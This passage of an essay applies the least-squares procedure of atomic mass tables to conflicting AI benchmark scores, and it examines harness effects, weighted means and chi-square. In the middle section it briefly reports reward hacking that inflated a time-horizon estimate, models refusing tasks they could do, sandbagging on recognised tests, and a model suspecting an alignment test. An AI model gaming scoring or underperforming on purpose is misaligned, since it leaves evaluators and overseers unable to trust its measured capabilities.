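# Reconciling conflicting AI benchmark scores with the least-squares method of atomic mass tables

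## Atomic mass tables, benchmark scores and the problem they share

The Atomic Mass Evaluation (AME) is an international project that publishes recommended values for the masses of atoms. Its evaluators collect thousands of measurements, some of which contradict one another, and derive from them one mass and one uncertainty for each nuclide (a kind of atom with given numbers of protons and neutrons). They weight each measurement by its precision and solve for the masses that best fit all the data they accept. They also test the data for consistency, and they widen the uncertainty of some results and reject others. AI developers similarly publish conflicting scores for the same model on the same test, often because they ran the model inside different software. A reader who wants to know how capable the model is has to choose among the scores. The question is whether the mass evaluators' procedure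 could supply one trustworthy figure instead.

### Atomic masses and why their measurement is relative

An atomic mass is the mass of a neutral atom, including its electrons, at rest in its lowest energy state. Physicists state it in unified atomic mass units (u) or as the equivalent energy in kiloelectronvolts (keV). One u is a twelfth of the mass of a carbon-12 atom and is equivalent to about 931,494 keV. An atom has slightly less mass than its separate parts because the parts gave off energy when they bound together. According to the constants in Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), *The AME 2020 atomic mass evaluation (I)*, two free protons and two free neutrons have a total mass of 4.0319 u, while the helium-4 nucleus they can form has a mass of 4.0015 u. The difference of 0.0304 u is equivalent to a binding energy of about 28,300 keV.

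Physicists often need much smaller differences than that. *Recent Advances and Precision Measurements with the JYFLTRAP Double Penning Trap* (Ge, Ambrosio-Macias and colleagues, 2026) discusses a decay that is of interest for measuring the neutrino's mass. Dysprosium-159 decays to one state of terbium-159 with only 1.18 keV left over, while each atom has a mass of about 148 million keV.

Almost no experiment measures an atomic mass directly. In *A Lecture on the Evaluation of Atomic Masses*, Audi (2000) describes all mass determinations as relative, meaning that each one relates the masses of two nuclides, or in a few cases more.

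The most precise relations come from Penning traps, devices that hold a charged atom (an ion) in a strong magnetic field. An ion of mass $m$ and charge $q$ in a field $B$ circles at the cyclotron frequency $f = qB/2\pi m$, so a heavier ion circles more slowly. To get $m$ from $f$ alone, the experimenters would have to know the field as precisely as the mass they are after, and the field drifts. They measure a second ion of well-known mass in the same trap and divide. For ions of equal charge,

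$$\frac{f_{\text{ref}}}{f} = \frac{m}{m_{\text{ref}}},$$

and the field has dropped out. At JYFLTRAP, a trap in Jyväskylä, Finland, Ge and colleagues alternate between the two ions so that they can interpolate the drift.

Other relations come from energies. When a nuclide A absorbs a particle a and gives off a particle b, leaving nuclide B, the energy released equals the mass lost:

$$Q = M_A + M_a - M_b - M_B.$$

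Physicists usually know the masses of the light particles a and b far better than the other two, so the equation reduces to a measured difference between $M_A$ and $M_B$. In the most precise case, ordinary hydrogen captures a neutron and becomes heavy hydrogen. The energy released, about 2,224.6 keV, gives the difference between the combined mass of the neutron and ordinary hydrogen and the mass of heavy hydrogen to within 0.0004 keV. Radioactive decays give equations of the same kind, with no incoming particle.

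Relations between masses do not set the scale on their own. Multiplying every mass by the same factor leaves every ratio unchanged. Adding the same amount per proton and neutron to every mass leaves every reaction energy unchanged, because reactions conserve the total number of those particles. One mass therefore has to be fixed by agreement, and since 1960 that has been carbon-12, at exactly 12 u. According to Audi, physicists had previously used a sixteenth of the mass of oxygen-16 as their unit, while chemists used a sixteenth of the average mass of a standard mixture of oxygen's three stable isotopes. The chemists refused to switch to the physicists' unit because, they said, the change would make a difference of millions of dollars in the sale of chemicals. Joseph Mattauch, Truman Kohman and Aaldert Wapstra then calculated that a carbon-12 unit would shift the chemists' numbers by only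 a tenth as much as the physicists' unit would, and in the opposite direction, which led to a common unit.

Huang and colleagues draw the data as a network, with nuclides as points and measured relations as lines. A nuclide has an experimental mass in u only if a chain of lines connects it to carbon-12. They call a nuclide primary if the data reach it by several routes, and secondary if it depends on a single connection to another nuclide. Several routes can disagree. Suppose A is measured to be 5 keV heavier than B, B to be 3 keV heavier than C, and A to be 9 keV heavier than C. No three masses fit all three measurements. The evaluators resolve such conflicts with a least-squares adjustment, which finds the masses that minimize the overall disagreement with the measurements, taking each difference relative to the measurement's uncertainty.

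They also prefer to enter the original ratio or energy into the adjustment rather than the mass the experimenters calculated from it. If someone later improves the reference mass, every result that depends on it updates automatically. This is not always possible. Some time-of-flight instruments, for example, need a complicated calibration against many reference masses, and their users publish only the final mass.

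### The tables from 1955 to AME2020

Wapstra, who worked in Amsterdam, introduced the least-squares treatment in 1955. Naimi (2026), in *The Atomic Mass Evaluation (AME)*, counts eleven tables from 1955 through AME2020 and dates Georges Audi's flow-of-information matrix to 1986. Evaluators can use this matrix to work out how much each measurement contributes to each mass. Audi coordinated the evaluation for years and in 2008 set up the collaboration with China that still runs it. AME2020, published in March 2021, included 777 pieces of data that its predecessor, AME2016, did not have. Its first part lists all the input data, accepted and rejected, beside the adjusted values. The second, *The AME 2020 atomic mass evaluation (II)*, contains the recommended masses with their uncertainties and a table of the data's influence on the primary nuclides. A reader who doubts a mass can therefore look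 up which experiments produced it and which ones the evaluators left out.

In October 2025, Kondev and Chakma reported in *Update on AME & NUBASE* that the next edition had been delayed from 2024 to 2026, partly because of a staff shortage, and that new data had already improved the masses of more than 1,000 isotopes. In April 2026, Naimi announced the edition for September under the name AME2025, but it does not seem to have come out by early December. A review by Ge and colleagues and *Nuclear mass calculation based on anisotropic kernel ridge regression* (2026), both from November, still compare their results with AME2020, so AME2020 is apparently still the current edition. It is not known whether its successor will change the procedure.

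### Benchmarks, scores and harnesses

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A score is the result of applying that rule to one model's answers, most simply the percentage of tasks solved. *L2-Bench* (2026), for instance, has 1,000 tasks in second-language education. Each model attempts every task three times, and each attempt passes or fails on several criteria. *L2-Bench* treats its tasks as a sample from a much larger hypothetical set of similar tasks, and the overall score as an estimate with a standard error. On that view, a score has the same parts as a mass measurement: a number, an uncertainty, and a target quantity, which is what the number is supposed to estimate.

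A model always runs a benchmark inside a harness, or scaffold, which consists of the prompts, the tools the model can use, its memory, the number of retries, the budget of time or text, and the control logic that determines the next step. A model may solve programming tasks with a harness that lets it run its own code and correct the errors, even if it would fail them when only its first answer counted. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and the harness together, even where the results table names only the model. This problem appears in the scores published in September 2026 for Anthropic's model Opus 5, which differ on the same benchmark.

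### Uncertainty, error and chi-square

A result's standard uncertainty is its stated error, expressed as one standard deviation. Ge and colleagues give the energy available when tin-113 captures one of its own electrons as 1039.25(19) keV, meaning 1039.25 ± 0.19 keV. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the 0.19 is right, the true value has about a 68% chance of lying between 1039.06 and 1039.44 keV.

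Statistical error varies from one repetition to the next, and averaging reduces it. If a single run of a benchmark has a statistical uncertainty of 2 points, the average of four independent runs has an uncertainty of $2/\sqrt{4} = 1$ point. AI tests have a lot of statistical error. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that an AI judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance from a model's output. In another case, the estimated effect of a change to the system went from +23.3 to −9.3 percentage points between nominally identical repetitions.

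Systematic error is the same in every repetition, so averaging does not reduce it. Tin-113 has a long-lived excited state, an isomer, that lies 77.389 keV above the ground state. If the experimenters had mistaken one state for the other, their result would have been wrong by $77.389/0.19 \approx 407$ standard uncertainties, and a longer run would only have made the wrong value look more precise. Physicists seem to have confused two such states in lanthanum. Measurements at JYFLTRAP showed a pronounced bump in the energy needed to remove two neutrons from lanthanum nuclei, but the bump disappeared when an independent experiment found a ground state of lanthanum-149 with a lower mass. A harness whose time limit cuts the model off too early would cause the same sort of error in a benchmark score, because every run would score too low and the runs would still agree closely with one another.

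To combine several results for one quantity, physicists commonly take a weighted mean, in which the weight of a result is one over its squared standard uncertainty. *171Yb Reference Data* (2025), a compilation of properties of the ytterbium-171 atom, uses it wherever the literature offers more than one value. Take two invented scores for one model, 60 ± 1 and 64 ± 2. Their weights are $1/1^2 = 1$ and $1/2^2 = 0.25$, so the mean is

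$$\frac{1 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 64}{1.25} = 60.8,$$

with a standard uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.9$. The gain in precision depends on the two results being independent. In simulations of averaged AI scores, *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) found that extra independent measurements reduced the error, while exact copies of existing ones left it where it was.

Chi-square measures how badly the results disagree. It is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, each distance first divided by that result's standard uncertainty. Here it is

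$$\left(\frac{60-60.8}{1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{64-60.8}{2}\right)^2 = 0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2.$$

If the stated uncertainties are right, chi-square should on average equal the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of results minus one, here 1. Chance alone would produce a value of 3.2 or more about 7% of the time, so the two scores disagree somewhat more than expected, but both could be sound.

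Now let the second score be 70 ± 2. The mean rises to 62 and chi-square to 20, which chance would produce less than once in 100,000 cases. Yet the uncertainty of the mean is still 0.9, because its formula uses only the stated uncertainties and ignores how far apart the scores are. The scores disagree too much to justify publishing 62 ± 0.9. Much of the mass evaluators' procedure is meant to handle such disagreements.

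### An untried transfer

As far as the research literature shows, nobody has applied that procedure to AI scores, although an attempt on a blog or forum could easily have gone unnoticed. Using it to combine 60 ± 1 and 70 ± 2 into a single figure with a justified uncertainty is a proposal that still needs testing.

The closest method to a mass adjustment is a regression in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers eight models and four harnesses. It treats each score as the sum of a term for the model, a term for the harness, a random term for the difficulty of the benchmark, and a leftover error. The model terms spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as the harness terms, so the choice of harness is unlikely to reverse the order of a strong model and a weak one, but it could easily reverse the order of models close to each other at the top of a ranking. The regression assumes the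 same error variance for every score, whereas a mass adjustment gives more weight to more precise results. It also uses a single term per harness for all models, so if a harness helps one model and hinders another, the difference shows up only as leftover error.

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) is closer to the mass evaluators' statistics but further from benchmarks. It deals with errors in datasets that researchers mine from the scientific literature for use in AI. It tests groups of reported values with the consistency factor, or Birge ratio, which is the square root of chi-square per degree of freedom. The factor is about 1 for results that agree within their uncertainties, and $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ for the invented scores of 60 and 70. When the factor is large, the paper recommends checking whether the group mixes two different experimental conditions before calling any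 value wrong.

Physicists who measure traces of radioactivity have run into the same difficulty. A recent approach to assays of nominally identical parts averages the results and multiplies the uncertainty by the Birge ratio. *An improved statistical treatment for radioassay-based background projection incorporating part-to-part variation* (2026) argues that this method was meant for repeated measurements of one quantity with unknown systematic errors. If the parts really differ, the scatter reflects those differences, and a wider error bar on the average misdescribes it. Similarly, scores of 60 and 70 from two harnesses could both be correct.

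## Whether two harnesses measure the same quantity

A weighted mean is only useful if all the results in it measure the same quantity. Two laboratories that measure the same nuclide meet this condition, because an atom has the same mass in every trap, but two benchmark scores may not. Anyone who averages a 60 from one harness with a 70 from another assumes that the model has a single level of capability on the benchmark, that every run estimates this level, and that the harness only adds an error that averages out as more results are included. If these assumptions hold, the mean is a better estimate than either score. Otherwise it is unclear what the mean estimates.

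### Capability and budget

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (short words or pieces of words) a model can use on a task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which a model had to break into a simulated computer network, called a cyber range. When the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, though OpenAI does not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. Performance was still improving at the highest limit, so even that result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI concludes that capability is often "resource-dependent rather than a fixed quantity".

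Scores also depend on how much the model reasons. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores in the benchmark's standard harness ranging from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. More effort did not always help, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score at low effort.

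A model could still have a single level of capability if evaluators first fix the budget and the effort, just as water has a single boiling point at a given pressure, which reference tables state. But two scores obtained with different budgets estimate different quantities, like boiling points measured at different altitudes.

Even with a fixed budget, evaluators must choose what to report. Where success can be measured over repeated attempts, OpenAI recommends considering the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If each attempt costs $2 and succeeds independently 5% of the time, a success costs $2/0.05 = $40 on average. Someone who can easily recognize a success and try again may care more about the $40 than about the 5%. A second model that succeeds 10% of the time at $8 an attempt would have twice the success rate, but each success would also cost twice as much, $80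 on average.

### Runs that estimate something else

METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, summarizes a model's abilities as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects the model to succeed with a given probability. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model earned credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Averaging the two figures to get 9.5 hours would make no sense, because they come from the same runs and differ only in what counts as a success. The evaluator has to decide which definition is right.

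OpenAI lists other ways a run can fail to measure what it is meant to. A model may refuse a task it could have done. It may have seen the answers in its training data, or find them online during the test. Some tasks are impossible because a file is missing or the answer key is wrong. A model may also deliberately underperform because it recognizes the test, which is called sandbagging. Each of these pushes the score in one direction, so they are systematic errors.

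Sandbagging is especially hard to quantify. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might get its deployment blocked. The model still answered correctly, but reviewers found at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of its reasoning samples, compared with none in the control condition. This makes the good result less reassuring, but an evaluator cannot use it to work out how many points to add to the uncertainty.

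Sometimes the harness changes the task. ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure how well a model explores games it has never seen. Agno, which sells software for building agents, reports a score of 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that supplies the model with notes from its earlier runs. A model with such notes no longer has to discover how the games work. The score may be correct as a measure of how well Sol uses its notes, but it belongs in a different column from first-attempt scores.

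Equipment faults can have a similar effect. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared companies that host the same open models and found that some returned empty answers or cut them off early. In one set of runs of the science quiz GPQA Diamond, the chosen reasoning effort was not passed correctly to the host, and three nominally different settings performed the same. The benchmark's execution environment, such as the isolated computer on which a model runs its code, usually matters less than the harness's prompts and tools. Epoch AI considers its effect moderate by comparison, and typically small unless the environment is broken or the model can exploit it.

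Epoch AI also mentions that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23. This 4.6-point range is large enough to matter when comparing two similar models.

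### Why harness effects are not ordinary errors

Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone changes the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface through which the harness reaches the model can also have a large effect. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax of a 23-point difference on tau-bench, where the model deals with a simulated user, between MiniMax's own interface and the widely used Chat Completions format. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies have an interest in showing that other people's setups understate their models, but a later dispute over ARC-AGI-3 makes effects of this size believable.

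After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary (compaction). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote only a sixth as many tokens. The comparison was imperfect because OpenAI's limit was 175,000 tokens instead of characters. OpenAI argues that the two limits are similar in practice, because nearly all the text consists of game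 grids in which one character is one token.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra under both conditions itself. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context-management features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
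|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter runs also cost less, at about $17,000 against $26,000 at maximum effort. The adapter scored more than 35 points higher at every effort level, whereas random errors would sometimes have favored the Standard harness, and the cause of the difference is known. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so small differences within a column may be due to chance. Repeating the runs would make both scores more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

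An average of such scores depends on how many evaluators chose each harness. Suppose three groups reproduced Astra's best Standard score of 62.7% and one group reproduced its best adapter score of 99.9%. The plain average would be 72.0%. If three groups had used the adapter and one the Standard harness, the average would be 90.6% for the same model.

Mixing harnesses also distorts comparisons between models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, which looks like an improvement of 92 points in two months. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, or about 55 points. The other 37 points came from the change of harness. The distinction mattered in public debate because, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI had "declared the AGI era on the strength of" the higher score.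 (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI with human-level abilities across the board.) ARC Prize published both scores and said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score also came with a provider adapter. ARC Prize's figure for the Standard harness was 70.3%, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). With the adapter, the two versions of Astra are practically indistinguishable because both are at the top of the scale. With the Standard harness, they are more than 7 points apart, which may be a real improvement, although a single run of each is weak evidence.

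Anthropic's Opus 5 probably has the largest reported score difference for a single model. ARC Prize lists it at 30.16%, while Strands Agents reports 99.95% with its own open-source harness. Strands Agents is promoting that harness and may not have used the same set of games, so the difference of almost 70 points should not count as a measured harness effect.

### Models that gain unequally

If a harness raised every model's score by the same amount, its effect would be easy to remove. An evaluator could measure this harness offset on a few models and subtract it from all the others. Write $s_{mh}$ for the score that model $m$ would average over many runs under harness $h$. With equal offsets,

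$$s_{mh} = a_m + b_h,$$

where $a_m$ belongs to the model and $b_h$ to the harness. The difference between two models is then $a_1 - a_2$ under any harness. In reality there is usually a third term, $c_{mh}$, for the amount by which a particular model gains more or less than the others. Statisticians call this an interaction. The difference between two models under harness $h$ becomes

$$(a_1 - a_2) + (c_{1h} - c_{2h}),$$

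and may change sign from one harness to another.

This happened in 2023 with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Users of a public leaderboard had noticed that Meta's model LLaMA-65B scored much lower there than in the paper that introduced it. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to the evaluation code by running eight models through three versions of it. The original code, from Berkeley, compared only the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and counted the most probable letter as its answer. Stanford's version, HELM, used whatever the model would have written next. If that was the word "Zygote", the answer was marked wrong, even if the correct letter was more probable than the other three. The version from the nonprofit EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the complete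 answers, including both the letter and the text after it. The prompts also differed slightly in wording.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI | EleutherAI minus original (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% | −14.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% | −12.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% | −3.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% | −9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% | −0.9 |
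| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% | +7.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% | +7.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% | +9.6 |

EleutherAI's version gives scores that average only 2.1 points lower than the original's. Correcting for this average would hardly help, because the offsets of individual models range from −14.8 to +9.6 points. LLaMA-65B is 7.8 points ahead of Falcon-40B with the original code and 3.9 points behind it with EleutherAI's.

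But the differences follow a pattern. With the original code, the three weakest models score little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They do noticeably better with EleutherAI's code, which compares full answers. Perhaps they had some idea of which answer was right but had not learned to express it as a letter. The strong models had learned to do this, and lost points when the code compared full answers instead. If so, the original code tests knowledge together with skill at multiple-choice exams, while EleutherAI's tests knowledge together with something else, such as a sense of which sentence sounds likely.

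These results are also the best argument for a latent ability, a capability that belongs to the model alone and that every harness measures imperfectly. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same in every harness. HELM and the original code agree to within 2.4 points on all eight models. Even EleutherAI's scores have a correlation of about 0.90 with the original ones, so a model that did well with one version generally did well with the other. The regression in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* also supports a latent ability, since its model terms spanned a much wider range than its harness terms. On ARC-AGI-3, the adapter only let Astra keep its own thoughts and added no information about the games, so whatever ability the adapter revealed was presumably already there.

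A defender of latent ability could also allow each harness its own scale as well as its own offset, as some latent-ability models do. A straight line through the eight pairs of MMLU scores has a slope of about 0.44, so a 10-point lead with the original code shrinks to about 4.4 points with EleutherAI's. The line explains why the weak models gained and most of the strong ones lost. But Falcon-40B lies 6.6 points above it and LLaMA-13B 4.5 points below. The three larger LLaMA models lie below the line and both Falcon models above it, which suggests that the two families differ in a way that a single number per model cannot capture.

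One reason to expect such differences to persist is that developers train their models for different harnesses. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning over a long conversation, so a harness that discards the reasoning removes something they rely on. A model trained to write thorough notes would lose less. Neither kind of training is wrong, but the difference weakens the idea that a model has an ability independent of any harness. Latent ability is a reasonable summary when the harnesses are similar or the models are far apart in ability. At the top of a ranking, where the models are close, the interaction between model and harness may well decide the order.

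### How mass evaluators treat unresolved isomers

The nearest equivalent in mass evaluation is a mixture of a nuclide's ground state and an isomer, whose excitation energy makes it slightly heavier. If a spectrometer cannot separate the two, it records a single peak between their masses. AME's evaluators need the ground-state mass, and Huang and colleagues describe how they extract it.

Let the ground state have mass $M_0$ and the excited state mass $M_0 + E_1$, with both quantities in energy units. If a fraction $x$ of the ions is excited, the blend has the mass

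$$m = (1-x)M_0 + x(M_0 + E_1) = M_0 + xE_1.$$

If the experimenters know $x$, the evaluators can simply subtract $xE_1$. Usually the publication does not give it, and the evaluators then treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The mean of this uniform distribution is $1/2$, so the best estimate of the ground-state mass is

$$M_0 = M_{\text{exp}} - \tfrac{1}{2}E_1,$$

where $M_{\text{exp}}$ is the measured value. The variance of $x$ is the average squared distance from its mean:

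$$\int_0^1 \left(x-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 dx = \left[\tfrac{1}{3}\left(x-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3\right]_0^1 = \tfrac{1}{24}+\tfrac{1}{24} = \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

The standard deviation of $x$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$, and not knowing the mixture contributes an uncertainty of $0.29E_1$ to the mass. The evaluators combine it with the uncertainty of the measurement, $\sigma_{\text{exp}}$, and that of the excitation energy, $\sigma_1$:

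$$\sigma_0^2 = \sigma_{\text{exp}}^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_1\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}E_1^2.$$

If a spectrometer measured an unknown mixture of tin-113 and its isomer, which lie 77.389 keV apart, the evaluators would lower the result by 38.7 keV and add an uncertainty of 22.3 keV. Even if the spectrometer were accurate to 1 keV, the ground-state mass would still be uncertain by at least that much. With two excited states, at $E_1$ and $E_2$, the same reasoning gives a correction of $(E_1+E_2)/3$ and an uncertainty of $0.236\sqrt{E_1^2+E_2^2-E_1E_2}$. If nobody has measured $E_1$, the evaluators estimate it, where possible from neighboring nuclides, and give the estimate a generous uncertainty.

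The evaluators never publish the average of the two states as the mass of the nuclide. Where the data allow, they list each state separately. AME2020 has experimental masses for 2,550 ground states and 406 excited isomers. If a decay energy assigned to a ground state turns out to belong to an isomer, the evaluators correct the input and explain why. New instruments are also making this procedure less necessary. For example, a recent Penning-trap technique resolved a state in niobium-104 only about 10 keV above the ground state.

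A benchmark score published without its harness poses a similar problem, but the arithmetic differs. Suppose the score came from one of two harnesses, A and B, with equal probability, and that the model scores $E$ points higher with B. To convert the score to harness A, an evaluator would have to subtract either 0 or $E$. No value in between is possible, because each run uses only one harness. The mean correction is again $E/2$, but its variance is

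$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0-\tfrac{E}{2}\right)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(E-\tfrac{E}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{E^2}{4},$$

so the uncertainty is $0.5E$ instead of $0.29E$. With the largest difference that Epoch AI gives for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, 11 points, the correction would be 5.5 ± 5.5 points. With Astra's difference of 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 it would be 18 ± 18, and the score would be close to worthless. In practice the score itself often gives the harness away, since a 98% for Astra could hardly have come from the Standard harness. Still, simply naming the harness would do more for the precision of such a score than many additional runs.

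The comparison with isomers fails in two ways. A nucleus has a ground state, the state with the lowest energy, to serve as the reference, but people have to choose a reference harness. Also, the excitation energy of tin-113 is the same in every laboratory, so anyone can use a published value to correct a measurement. The difference between two harnesses depends on the model, as the MMLU scores show, so a correction based on one model may be badly wrong for another.

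### Three possible targets

An evaluator who wants a single figure for a model could estimate its score under one agreed reference harness, $s_{mh_0}$. Another option is the model's score under strong elicitation, meaning a strong effort to draw out its best performance. This is the maximum of $s_{mh}$ over all the harnesses that a capable user could reasonably build within a given budget. A third option is the average over the harnesses people actually use, $\sum_h u_h s_{mh}$, where $u_h$ is harness $h$'s share of use.

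These targets can be far apart. In an invented example, two harnesses give scores of 60 ± 1 and 70 ± 2. If the target is the score on a reference harness, and the first harness is the reference, the answer is 60, and the second score can't be used until somebody measures the offset between the two. If the target is the score under strong elicitation, the answer is about 70 or more. If the target is the average over users, and equal numbers use each harness, the answer is 65 ± 1.1. The standard formula gives a weighted mean of 62, which matches none of these. It gives the first harness 80% of the weight because that score is more precise, so 62 would be the average over users only if 80% of them happened to use that harness.

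OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations separates two of these targets by the claim an evaluator wants to make. For a controlled comparison, such as "model A outperforms model B", it recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and using either a shared harness or a fixed set of standard ones. To show what a model can do, it recommends the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. If each model in a comparison has its own optimized harness, OpenAI asks evaluators to label the result as a comparison of systems. Epoch AI makes much the same division. It compares models with a standard harness and assesses the frontier with leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. ARC Prize reports its two harnesses separately because they "answer different evaluation questions". OpenAI sells models, while the other two mainly evaluate them, so their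 agreement is some evidence for the distinction.

A reference harness makes results repeatable, but the choice of harness can favor certain models even if it treats them all identically. After OpenAI published its results for Sol, ARC Prize defended its standardized setup as the fair way to compare models. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked important features. OpenAI suggests its own open-source harness, Codex CLI, as a common basis for coding tests, which would raise the concern that the harness favors OpenAI's models. Harnesses also become outdated. When METR moved to new evaluation software and expanded its set of tasks, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup so that old and new results would not get mixed up.

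Strong elicitation is the better target for judging what a model could do when used skillfully, for instance whether it is dangerous. A mean is unsuitable for estimating this, because a poor result from a weak harness lowers the mean but provides almost no information about the maximum. Taking the highest score tends to overestimate the maximum, because it favors lucky runs. If two harnesses are equally good and each score has a standard uncertainty $\sigma$, the higher score will on average be $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56\sigma$ too high, and the bias grows with the number of harnesses tried. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the best harness on one set of runs and measuring its score on another.

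It is also debatable how much help still counts as elicitation. Hugging Face considered choosing the version of MMLU with the highest average score, to "unlock" as much capability as possible. It took this to be the original code, although HELM's average over the eight models is slightly higher (42.6% against 42.3%). It also worried that restricting the model to four letters might help weak models too much. Epoch AI warns that adapting a harness to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. When ARC Prize tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, Astra built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human players had no such tools.

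An average over the harnesses in use, weighted by each one's share of use, would estimate the performance a typical customer can expect. It matches neither of OpenAI's two claims, although averaging over a fixed set of standard harnesses comes close. The main difficulty is finding out the shares, which would have to come from the companies that provide the models and harnesses. The average would also change whenever people switched harnesses, even if the model stayed the same, so it is better suited to a regularly updated index than to a reference table.

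Of these targets, the score under a reference harness best fits the mass evaluators' procedure. It is a single quantity that different groups can measure independently, so a weighted mean makes sense. Scores from other harnesses could still contribute, much as a measurement of an isomer can help determine a ground-state mass once the excitation energy is known. Somebody would first have to run the same model under both harnesses and measure the difference in score, with its uncertainty. To use that difference for a second model, the evaluator would have to assume that changing the harness shifts both models' scores equally, and add enough uncertainty to cover cases where it doesn't.

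## What the uncertainty of a score has to contain

If several groups run the same model in an agreed reference harness, the weights in the mean of their scores come from the uncertainties they state. The mean therefore depends on how honestly and completely each group reports its uncertainty.

### The best weights, and what an understated error does to them

Take two independent, unbiased results with standard uncertainties $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. If the mean gives a share $w$ to one and $1-w$ to the other, its variance is

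$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w\sigma_1^2 = (1-w)\sigma_2^2$, or

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

The mean is therefore most precise when each result's weight is proportional to one over its squared uncertainty. With more than two results, every pair has to meet the same condition.

Because each score is weighted by the inverse square of its stated uncertainty, a misstated uncertainty has a large effect. Suppose two laboratories both have a true uncertainty of 2 points, but one of them states 1. Its score gets four times its due weight and makes up 80% of the mean. The true uncertainty of that mean is $\sqrt{0.8^2 \times 2^2 + 0.2^2 \times 2^2} \approx 1.65$ points, modestly worse than the 1.41 for equal weights. The more serious error is in the uncertainty the formula reports, $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx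 0.89$, which is little more than half the true one. Any systematic error in the overconfident laboratory's score also enters the mean at 80% of its size instead of 50%.

### How AME keeps non-statistical errors from shrinking

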